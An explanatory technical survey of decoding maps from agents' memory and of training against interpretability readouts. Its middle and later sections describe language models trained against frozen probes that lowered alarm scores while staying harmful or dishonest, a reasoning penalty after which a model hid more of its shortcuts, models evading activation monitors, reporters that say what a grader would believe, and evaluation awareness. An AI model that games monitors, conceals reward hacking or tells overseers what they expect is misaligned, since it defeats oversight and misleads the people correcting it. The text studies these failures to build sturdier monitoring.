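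Under this constraint, the policy loses whatever the readable layer leaves out, so the choice of concepts matters more than it does for a map the policy doesn't depend on. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, count a concept as relevant if removing it would make the agent confuse states that need different actions.

Training is also sensitive to the weight of the concept loss. In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), agents with a bottleneck performed as well as ordinary ones when this weight was at most 0.5. They did worse above 0.75, and at 5 or more their performance fell to zero in every environment except the simplest, because the concept loss overwhelmed the reward.

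A bottleneck can also leak. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that a number that predicts a concept may also carry other information. A policy that reads decoded probabilities could learn to treat 0.301 and 0.302 as different signals, although a person would see the same shade on the map. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) proposes testing for this by deliberately corrupting the concepts, since performance should drop less if the model bypasses them. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, reduced leakage by penalizing how much the concept layer retains about the input, which also improved accuracy on their benchmarks.

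### Recovering a world model from behaviour

When a decoder produces a good map, it can be unclear whether the knowledge is in the agent, in the decoder or in the two together. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by using only the agent's choices. They prove that anyone who can give a sufficiently capable agent goals and watch its actions can work out how its environment behaves.

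The method asks the agent to bet. Suppose some action, taken in state $s$, leads to state $s'$ with an unknown probability $p$. The agent gets a goal with two options. If its first move is left, it must then try the action $n$ times and reach $s'$ at most $k$ times. If its first move is right, it must reach $s'$ more than $k$ times. A capable agent goes right when $k$ is small and left when $k$ is large, and it switches when $k$ is near $pn$. Repeating the question for different values of $k$ therefore reveals $p$. If the agent's success rate on goals with up to $n$ consecutive steps is always at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible rate, the error of the estimate $\hat p$ is at most

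$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $p=0.3$, $\delta=0.1$ and $n=101$, this is about 0.07. The error shrinks as the agent handles longer goals. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about these probabilities can be inferred from the choices of an agent that only pursues immediate outcomes.

However, the theorem doesn't validate a decoded map. It recovers the rules for how the world changes, whereas a map shows where things are now. Richens and colleagues also state that the theorem proves the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. Finally, the theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of the world, so the agent doesn't need a map of anything hidden.

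Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the world. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to true states and have no time limit. After its first move, the agent can wander at random and still do as well as possible, and it may reach a goal without noticing. It only has to know which of the two options is more likely to succeed. Such an agent could know exactly how a prey tends to move but have no idea where it is.

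## Keeping the readout informative when training acts on it

A decoder fitted to a frozen agent may misread the agent's memory, but it can't change it. Once the decoder's output enters the loss, training changes the memory to improve that output, and the output may improve even if what it was meant to measure stays the same. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable when it is optimized. How much this affects a decoded map depends on what the loss rewards.

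### Accuracy targets and appearance targets

A map loss is an accuracy target because it rewards the readout for matching a known fact. An appearance target, such as a penalty whenever a probe detects signs of dishonesty in a language model, rewards the readout for showing a particular result regardless of the facts.

The gradients of the two targets differ. Let $z$ be a decoder's score for one cell, $p$ the probability that it computes from this score, and $y$ the truth, which is 1 if the prey is there and 0 if it isn't. For a cross-entropy map loss, and for a penalty equal to the score itself,

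$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{map}}}{\partial z} = p-y, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{penalty}}}{\partial z} = 1.$$

Training on the map loss raises the score if the prey is in the cell and lowers it if the cell is empty. This loss can be low in both situations only if the memory distinguishes them, so leaving the prey out of the memory doesn't reduce it. The penalty, by contrast, lowers the score in both situations.

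Suppose a probe gives dishonest answers a score of 2 and honest ones −2, and raises an alarm at any score above 0. If training shifts every score down by 3, dishonest answers score −1 and honest ones −5. The alarm no longer goes off, although the model is as dishonest as before. The two groups are still 4 apart, so a new threshold at −3 would separate them. The penalty would also have fallen if training had made the model honest or had erased the difference between the two groups in the part of the network that the probe reads.

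### How a map loss can become an appearance target

A delivery robot's map might have a channel for holes in the ground. To make the robot take safer paths, its designer adds a penalty of $\mu p$ to the squared error for each cell near the path, where $p$ is the decoded probability of a hole. If $m$ is the true probability given the memory, the expected loss is then lowest at $p = m - \mu/2$. With $\mu = 0.4$, the map shows 10 percent for a cell with a 30 percent chance of a hole. It shows zero for every cell with a chance of 20 percent or less, so the loss no longer trains the memory to distinguish a 5 percent chance from a 15 percent one.

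The penalty also fails to reward safer paths because, like the map loss itself, it never rewards an action.

Subtracting the penalty from the reward would affect the robot's actions, but how it does so depends on how the penalty is calculated. Suppose 2 percent of cells have holes and the robot loses a point for each cell that its map gives more than a 50 percent chance of having a hole. A robot that inspects the cells ahead will lose a point for about one cell in 50, while the map of a robot that never looks will show 2 percent everywhere and incur no penalty, so this reward favors not looking. Subtracting each cell's hole probability instead would avoid the problem as long as the map stays calibrated, because inspecting a cell changes its probability from 2 percent to either 0 or 100 percent, and the average is still 2 percent.

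Rewarding confident maps distorts them too. If the designer subtracts $\kappa(p-\tfrac12)^2$ from the squared error, the best output becomes $\tfrac12 + (m-\tfrac12)/(1-\kappa)$. With $\kappa = 0.5$, a 70 percent chance appears as 90 percent, and anything above 75 percent appears as certain. Singh and colleagues also rewarded how the output looks, though their reward was for using a variety of confidence labels instead of for certainty.

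A calibration check against the true maps would reveal these distortions. But no simulator records whether a language model is being honest, so researchers who train on an honesty readout have to rely on labeled examples.

### Language models trained against probes

Researchers in Zurich and Tübingen tested such training in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026). They used language models with 7 to 14 billion weights and two undesired properties, dishonesty and compliance with harmful requests. A probe read the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes for each token (a word or part of a word), and gave a positive score $z$ if it detected the property. With a single probe, the loss was

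$$L = \frac{1}{|\mathcal T|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal T}\max\big(0,\,1+z(h_t)\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{base}}\,\|\,p_\theta).$$

$\mathcal T$ is the set of tokens in responses the model has just written, and $h_t$ holds the activations at token $t$. The first term reaches zero once every score is −1 or lower. The second term keeps the model's predictions on ordinary requests close to the original model's, so that it doesn't lose its other abilities.

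The researchers compared three ways of handling the probe: keeping it frozen, continuing to train it after every model update, and training a new one from scratch each time. When they refit the probe, they used the same labeled texts as before, but with the current model's activations.

When the probe was frozen, the loss fell to zero but the model kept complying with harmful requests. The scores of harmful and harmless responses had moved down together until both were on the safe side of the probe's fixed boundary, much as in the example above, but the two groups were still easy to separate.

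Refitting the probe made the training work. Harmful compliance fell substantially with little loss of general ability, and the direction the probe read turned by up to about 90 degrees during training. Training a new probe from scratch had similar effects, so the training's success depended on fitting the probe to the current activations.

The honesty test measured whether a model's answers under pressure contradicted beliefs it had stated earlier. On 100 test prompts, the honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, to 0.75 with a set of linear probes, and to 0.70 with a set of nonlinear probes. When a user demanded an article proving that *T. rex* never existed, the original model wrote it, while the trained model objected that the claim was false.

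The responses to harmful requests were less satisfactory, and at most 1 percent were explicit refusals. The models often reinterpreted the request as something harmless or only appeared to comply, and many responses were disrupted text. A map loss has a correct value for every cell, whereas an appearance target rules out certain readouts but leaves open what the model should do instead.

After training, the researchers fitted new linear probes to the models. The table gives their AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random example with the property higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

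| | Mistral 7B, harmfulness | Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | Qwen3 14B, dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Trained against one linear probe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Trained against a set of nonlinear probes | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

Fresh probes did about as well on the harmfulness models trained against frozen probes as on those trained against updated probes. Their AUCs on the frozen-probe models were 0.85 to 0.90, even where the frozen probe itself had failed. Updating the probe during training therefore explains the better behaviour, but not why the property remained detectable.

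These results come from short training runs of 30 to 50 steps. The fresh probes were also fitted and tested on prepared texts, so their scores show that the model still represents harmful and harmless text differently, but are weaker evidence that a probe would catch the trained model's own misbehaviour. On the benchmark used to measure honesty, fresh probes were mediocre detectors even before training, with an AUC of 0.73. Afterwards the AUC was 0.72 or 0.69, a drop small enough to be chance with 100 examples of each kind.

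### The training method matters

Training can also use a probe's score without passing gradients through the probe. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) compared training with and without these gradients on a one-billion-weight Gemma model, using toxic comments from online discussions.

In the preference training, the model wrote five responses to each comment, and a probe picked the least and most toxic. Training then made the least toxic response more likely relative to the most toxic one. For comparison, an ordinary text classifier picked the responses instead of the probe. In the penalty training, the model learned to imitate the toxic comments, and the loss included a frozen probe's estimate of toxicity. The penalty training is meant for developers who want a model to learn from unfiltered text without becoming more toxic.

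The untrained model gave toxic responses 22 to 23 percent of the time. The table shows the results after training, including AUCs for probes held out of training and for probes refitted afterwards.

| Training | Toxic responses | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, text classifier picks | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preference, one probe picks | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
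| Preference, ten probes pick | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Imitation, no penalty | 38% | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Imitation, penalty from one probe | 35% | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Imitation, penalty from ten probes | 35% | 0.943 | 0.957 |

When training included a penalty from one probe, that probe's AUC was 0.942, compared with 0.974 without the penalty. Refitted probes reached 0.973, so the information could still be decoded. Wehner and Fritz think the penalty mostly lowered all the scores while keeping their order, which matches what happened to the frozen probes in the Zurich and Tübingen experiments.

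Preference training with probes left toxicity easier to detect than preference training with the text classifier. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training with probes gives the model an incentive to keep the features that the probe reads. However, once the probe has picked the responses, the loss depends only on the text, so moving the activations away from the probe doesn't lower it. The same is true when a classifier picks the responses, so this explains why the model didn't evade the probe but not why toxicity was harder to detect after training with the classifier. The difference may be noise, since Wehner and Fritz ran each experiment once and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so 11 and 15 percent are only four responses apart.

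They also warn that they can't tell whether preference training removed toxic reasoning or left it in place behind non-toxic responses. A high AUC after training is consistent with both, because a network may need to represent toxicity to avoid producing it, and a network that still reasons toxically behind non-toxic responses also represents it.

Refitting has limits as well. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that when training acted against a fixed direction representing a concept, the network encoded the concept along a new direction, which a refitted linear probe could read. But when the researchers refitted the direction often during training, the concept moved into a nonlinear code that only a nonlinear probe could recover.

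A linear probe can miss a fact that is fully present. Suppose a network stores "yes" as either (1, 1) or (−1, −1) and "no" as either (1, −1) or (−1, 1), each equally often. Both numbers average zero for "yes" and for "no", and no weighted sum of them separates the two answers, even though their product is 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". The paper reports largely favorable results for monitoring so far, but leaves open whether they will hold for the largest models. Wehner and Fritz also cite work by Gupta and Jenner, who found that language models can learn to evade some monitors of their internal activity.

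### A penalty that reached written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. People read this text to see how the model reached its answer, so it is a readout in words, and training can distort it in the same way. Google's safety and security report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes an example from a small training run separate from any production model. The run penalized the model for taking shortcuts, meaning ways to score well without doing the task as intended, and the penalty accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning.

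*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results in which open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61 percent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline in mentions.

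If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have increased from 11 to 46, and openly mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Most of the 61 percent drop would then reflect briefer or vaguer wording. Anyone monitoring only the terms would have concluded that the model was improving.

### Whether to train on readouts at all

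Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, argued in 2025 that developers should never train on interpretability signals, and called doing so "the most forbidden technique". *Can reasoning models avoid the most forbidden technique* quotes his rule that developers may train on a model's final output, but never on the method that produced it or on the technique they use to analyze that method. Developers use that technique to detect misbehavior, and Mowshowitz expects that training on it will teach the model to defeat it, leaving them unable to detect misbehavior when they most need to.

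*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* presents its results as evidence against a categorical ban on training on internal signals. On this view, developers can train on these signals if they keep refitting the probes and then check with fresh ones that the property is still detectable. Like the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, the paper calls for more experiments on both the benefits and the risks.

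*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* takes a middle position, accepting training on interpretability signals as long as no capabilities training happens at the same time or later. Such training could bring the bad behaviour back in a form that is harder to detect. Developers would also have to run their evaluations on the model as it was before the interpretability training, and make that version equally available. An appearance penalty on an agent's map would usually break the first condition, because reward and the map loss train the agent at the same time.

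Mowshowitz's rule, taken literally, would also forbid the map loss of Luo and colleagues, which trains on a decoder's output. But the reason for the rule doesn't apply there, because hiding the prey from the decoder would increase the loss. The rule makes much more sense for appearance targets. Frozen probes and Google's accidental penalty both produced the failure Mowshowitz describes. Refitting prevented it in small models over a few dozen steps. That is a good reason to study refitting further, but not yet enough to rely on it where an undetected failure would be dangerous.

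Even if the map loss is accurate, a decoder used in training is no longer an independent check on the agent, so designers need another one.

### What carries over to map decoders

A jointly trained map decoder adapts as the agent's memory changes, just as the continuously updated probes adapted to the language models. But the probes and the language models had opposing objectives. Each probe learned to separate good from bad examples, while the model learned to lower the probe's scores. The map decoder and the agent's memory both learn to reduce the same error, so nothing in the map loss favors moving information to where the decoder can't read it.

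An outdated decoder is still a risk here. If a designer drops the map loss near the end of training, as Marza and colleagues did with their extra losses, the format of the agent's memory may keep changing while the decoder stays the same. The map could then be wrong even though the memory still encodes where everything is. Refitting the decoder on the finished agent would correct this.

Map decoders are also easier to refit well than the harmfulness probes, which were refitted on the same 1,500 labeled texts each time. A simulator supplies a true map for every new episode, so researchers can refit the decoder to what the agent currently does, including in situations it reached only after its behaviour changed.

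The improvements in behaviour don't carry over to training on a map's errors. The probes measured properties of the model's own responses, so lowering the probes' scores could make the responses more honest. A map describes the world, and an agent with an accurate map can still ignore it or use it badly.

### A second decoder, fresh refits and behavioural tests

A simple precaution is to attach a second decoder to the hidden state and stop its gradient before it reaches the agent, so that it learns from the same true maps but its errors never shape the memory. Gregor and colleagues trained their map decoder this way. Researchers can also freeze an early copy of this second decoder to check whether the memory's format drifts.

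Designers also have to keep the second decoder's score out of other decisions. If a designer trains 20 agents and keeps the one with the best held-out score, that selection optimizes the score. Designers can choose among agents using one set of worlds and one decoder, and save a different set and a different decoder for the final check.

Using decoders of different designs also helps. Wehner and Fritz's ten probes read quite different directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.25, but they were all linear, so they would all have missed the code in the "yes" and "no" example. A small nonlinear decoder could catch it. Comparing the saved copy with two fresh decoders, each tested on new worlds, helps locate a problem.

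| Saved copy | Fresh linear decoder | Fresh nonlinear decoder | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Good | The information is still there in the same format |
| Poor | Good | Good | The memory's format has shifted or rotated |
| Poor | Poor | Good | The memory now uses a nonlinear code |
| Poor | Poor | Poor | The information is gone, or none of these decoders can read it |

This comparison is valid only if the saved copy and a fresh linear decoder both worked before the change in training. If the walls of a maze were never linearly readable, as in the mazes of Pasukonis and colleagues, the third row is not evidence of a change. A nonlinear decoder still needs the usual controls for what it can work out by itself.

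Behavioural tests should measure what the readout is supposed to indicate. Researchers could place holes where the delivery robot has a chance to see them, then count how often it drives into one. They should run the same worlds before and after any change to the loss and compare the results with the maps. If the maps show fewer holes near the path but the robot falls in just as often, the training has changed the readout but not the driving. They should also record how often the robot inspects the ground ahead, since a robot that has stopped looking may have few accidents in easy worlds and many in harder ones.

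## Relying on the map where no ground truth exists

The scores, calibration checks and refits described so far all need true maps. A delivery robot working in a real warehouse has no simulator to supply them, so nobody can check its decoded map at each step. People also have the most reason to read the map there, because the robot could run into someone.

### Failures in unfamiliar places

A decoder's output depends on what the memory holds and on how common things were in the training worlds. Suppose 2 percent of cells had holes in the simulator, but 20 percent do in the yard where the robot now works. The robot sees a dark patch, which is ten times as likely to appear at a hole as on solid ground. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the patch is a hole is 17 percent in the simulator and 71 percent in the yard. A decoder that was perfectly calibrated in training would still show 17 percent in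 the yard.

Someone who knew the share of holes in the yard could correct the map. Before any evidence, the odds of a hole are 2 to 98 in the simulator and 20 to 80 in the yard, or 12.25 times as high. Multiplying the decoded odds by 12.25 gives the right odds for the yard, provided that dark patches are as informative there as they were in the simulator.

In an unusual place, the agent's hidden state may resemble nothing in the decoder's training data. The decoder will still output a map, but it may draw a typical layout that has little to do with the hidden state. The decoder of Wijmans and colleagues did this to some extent even in ordinary buildings, where it added second walls to make corridors.

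The policy and the decoder can also fail separately. For example, a robot's memory might track its position from both its wheels and its camera. If the two estimates always agreed in training, the policy may have learned to use the wheel estimate and the decoder the camera estimate. When the wheels slip on a wet floor, the map then shows the right position, but the robot steers as if it were somewhere else. In the dark, the camera estimate fails, so the map is wrong even though the robot still drives well.

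A map also can't show anything it has no channel for. If the channels are walls, people and holes, a patch of spilled oil appears as free floor, even if the robot's memory records that its wheels slipped there. Lee and colleagues could watch their robot's friction estimate change on a wet whiteboard only because they gave the decoder an output for friction. Most maps leave out plans for the same reason. Bush and colleagues could read the Sokoban agent's plans because they fitted a probe to its future moves, whereas a map of walls and boxes would have shown only the present board.

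One sign of a missing channel is that the robot keeps steering around an area its map shows as empty. But this could also come from an error in an existing channel or an odd habit in the policy. To add the right channel, the designers have to guess what the robot is avoiding and find labeled examples of it.

### Two decoders that fit the same labels

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a general form of this problem. In its example, a model predicts what cameras will show, and a planner uses those predictions to find actions whose results look good. Some of these actions would tamper with the cameras so that the pictures look good whatever really happens. The model may represent the tampering internally even though it isn't visible in the pictures. The problem is how to train the model to report such facts.

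Training can produce either of two kinds of reporter. A "direct translator" reports what the model internally represents, while a "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from the evidence they have. If people judge every training example correctly, both reporters get a perfect score.

The same thing can happen with a map. Suppose a robot has learned in simulation to cope with camera faults, and its designers now want a decoder for a real warehouse. They freeze the robot's weights and record it at work. People mark in the camera images whether the corridor ahead is blocked, and the designers fit a decoder to these labels. The camera works throughout the recordings, so every label is right.

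Later, the camera freezes on an image of an empty corridor. The robot drives five meters while the image stays the same, so its memory can register the fault. Then its wheels meet resistance. Suppose 10 percent of corridors are blocked, and the wheels meet resistance in 90 percent of blocked corridors and 5 percent of clear ones, where they may catch on a loose cable. Without a usable image, the probability that the corridor is blocked is

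$$\frac{0.1\times 0.9}{0.1\times 0.9 + 0.9\times 0.05} = 0.67.$$

The table shows the probability each of two decoders gives that a corridor is blocked. One decoder reports what the memory supports, and the other copies what a person would conclude from the image.

| Situation | Reports what the memory supports | Copies a person's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Recording: camera works, corridor clear, wheels catch on a cable | 0% | 0% |
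| Recording: camera works, corridor blocked | 100% | 100% |
| In use: camera frozen on a clear corridor, wheels meet resistance | 67% | 0% |

The labels can't distinguish these decoders. The copying decoder may even be easier to learn, because it only needs to find the image's content in the memory, while the other also has to determine whether the image can be trusted.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem mathematically. In one of its examples, an AI answers questions about the weather using reports from a station whose wind gauge has jammed and always shows "no wind". An honest AI gives the answer it considers most probable given everything it has observed, so it would have to rely on the other measurements or on how windy the place usually is. An "evaluation simulator" instead gives the answer its grader would believe.

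They proved that training can produce an evaluation simulator even if the grader never makes a mistake in training. It is enough that the grader would be wrong in some situation outside training and that the training method has no preference among agents that do equally well. If the grader does make mistakes in training and the agent can learn to predict them, every agent that does as well as possible is an evaluation simulator. In the warehouse, this would happen if the camera had sometimes frozen during the recordings and people had marked those corridors as clear.

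The theorem about perfect grading shows that the failure is possible, but not how likely it is. It doesn't rule out methods that favor some agents for reasons other than their answers, such as how they compute those answers. It also assumes that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so it doesn't cover the problem of missing channels.

Map decoders have an advantage here if their labels come from a simulator, which records the true state. Designers can freeze the simulated camera in some episodes, so that a decoder that copies the image has a higher loss than one that tracks the true state. Miki and colleagues trained with corrupted sensor readings, and their decoded terrain departed from the sensor readings when a foot sank into a foam block. But for faults the simulator leaves out, the labels again fit both kinds of decoder.

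*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model under oversight that ranges from poor to good, and telling the model the quality each time. In use, the model is asked for output that an ideal evaluator would approve. The paper argues that models often have the necessary knowledge before they reliably express it. As evidence, it cites findings that models can estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that researchers can find truth-related directions in a model's activations without labels. For the warehouse, designers could label some recordings from the camera alone, some from the camera and a laser scanner, and some from a full survey. They would give the decoder the type of label as an input during training, then request a survey-quality map in use. The decoder would still have to generalize correctly to faults that every labeling method missed.

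Christiano argued in a talk that even a partial solution to this problem would do much to make powerful AI safe to deploy. It would only have to cover the easy cases, where people can be fairly sure what the model knows and can put it into words. Whether a corridor is blocked is such a case, and researchers can stage the sensor fault themselves, so decoded maps would be convenient for testing proposed solutions.

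### Translating internal activity into text

A decoder that writes text isn't limited to a fixed list of channels. *LatentQA* describes one that answers open-ended questions about a language model's activations, after training on activations paired with questions and answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that such training works only on data where researchers can find out what the activations encode. Training a map decoder has the same limitation.

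Their own method needs no such answers. One language model turns an activation vector $h$ into a written description, and another turns the description back into a vector $\hat h$. Training reduces $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$, so the description has to carry information about the vector, but nothing requires it to be true or even readable. They score the result by the fraction of variance explained ($R^2$), and their trained systems reach 0.6 to 0.8.

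One of their examples resembles the frozen camera. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and that it registered the discrepancy while giving its answer. A separate method for tracing the model's computation also found the early answer. In this case the readout matched what the model had worked out instead of the false input, although the reported answer already suggested that the model had worked out 491 itself.

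Individual claims in the descriptions are much less reliable. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, 64 percent of the Opus 4.6 system's claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28 percent of its claims about a particular person or thing and 24 percent of its claims about a detail. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for themes and trust a specific claim more if it recurs at several points in the text.

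*How robust are natural language autoencoders* also reports on a system trained on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, starting from deliberately false descriptions. It explained 68 percent of the variance, compared with 70 percent for one with a normal start, yet 99.3 percent of its claims were implausible. Even after a normal start, the share of plausible claims fell from 21 to 7.6 percent as the reconstruction improved. One likely reason is that much of the vector reflects the latest word, which even the false descriptions usually quoted correctly.

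Researchers could look for channels missing from a map by having a network try to rebuild the hidden state from it. If the network fails, the hidden state probably holds something the map leaves out, though the test wouldn't show what that is or whether the policy uses it. A good reconstruction wouldn't prove the map true, as the experiment with false descriptions shows.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested their readout on whether a model believes it is being evaluated, which nobody can observe directly. They created situations that should make this belief stronger or weaker. The readout's descriptions mentioned evaluation more often in test transcripts than in ordinary use, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic. The method flagged two of 50 transcripts of real coding work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. A similar test for the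 robot would vary how much evidence it gets that a corridor is blocked and check that the decoded probability rises and falls with it. This would show that the map responds in the right direction, but not that 30 percent on the map means a 30 percent chance.

Anthropic used these descriptions when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team now focuses more on research that can help safety work within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs may catch fewer problems. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that read a model's activations directly. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), many monitoring techniques are new, and researchers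 still know little about how well they work or where they fail.

### Checks that work without a simulator

A robot can save its decoded maps and compare them with what it observes later. If its map gave a 30 percent chance of a hole around a corner, the robot finds out whether there is one when it turns the corner. With enough of these cases, it can check whether the map's probabilities are calibrated in the place where it works.

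However, this covers only places the robot goes. If it avoids cells where its memory suggests a hole, it may discover holes it missed but never its false alarms. Inspecting a random sample of cells solves this. If 200 random cells contain no errors, the error rate is below about 1.5 percent with 95 percent confidence, assuming the errors are independent. Errors in the same room are often correlated, so the sample should cover many rooms. Objects may also move before the robot sees them, and the same sensor can misread a glass door twice. In any case, these checks come after the robot has acted.

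Designers can get ground truth sooner by surveying a real building and driving the robot through it, which tests the decoder with real sensors and floors. They can also freeze the camera and see whether the map follows the frozen image or the other evidence. These tests still miss features nobody thought to record and faults nobody thought to stage. As with held-out decoders, designers need to save some sites for the final check.

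Comparing several decoders fitted to the same memory requires no true map at all. Let $p_1,\dots,p_n$ be their outputs for one cell, $\bar p$ the average output and $q$ the correct probability. Then

$$\frac1n\sum_i (p_i-q)^2 = (\bar p-q)^2 + \frac1n\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2.$$

The last term measures disagreement, and computing it doesn't require $q$. If four decoders output 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, the term is 0.16, so their average squared error is at least 0.16 whatever the correct probability is. When decoders disagree, some of them must be wrong, but they can also agree on a wrong value. For example, decoders trained in the same simulator could all show 17 percent for the dark patch in the yard even if that is wrong.

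Designers can also search for disagreement by training two decoders to agree on the labeled data but differ as much as possible on hidden states recorded while the agent is in use. For the frozen camera, this might produce one decoder that shows 67 percent and another that shows 0. The designers would learn that their labels don't determine the answer, but not which decoder to believe.

An alarm for unfamiliar hidden states checks the memory itself. A common measure is

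$$d^2=(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average hidden state in training and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together. For a memory of 64 numbers, $d^2$ averages 64 over the training states, and the alarm goes off when it is far above that. It can go off when the map is fine, because a decoder may still read an unusual memory correctly. It can also miss a shift that matters. If the state is three standard deviations from the average in one direction and typical in all the others, $d^2$ is about 72. If the training states are roughly normally distributed, their values already have a standard deviation of about 11, so 72 would not stand out.

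A sensor fault that produces an ordinary input is even harder to detect. When the camera first freezes on the empty corridor, the hidden state is the same as in any other empty corridor. Until the robot has moved far enough to detect that the image isn't changing, the alarm doesn't go off and the decoders can all show a clear path, even if someone has just pushed a cart into it.
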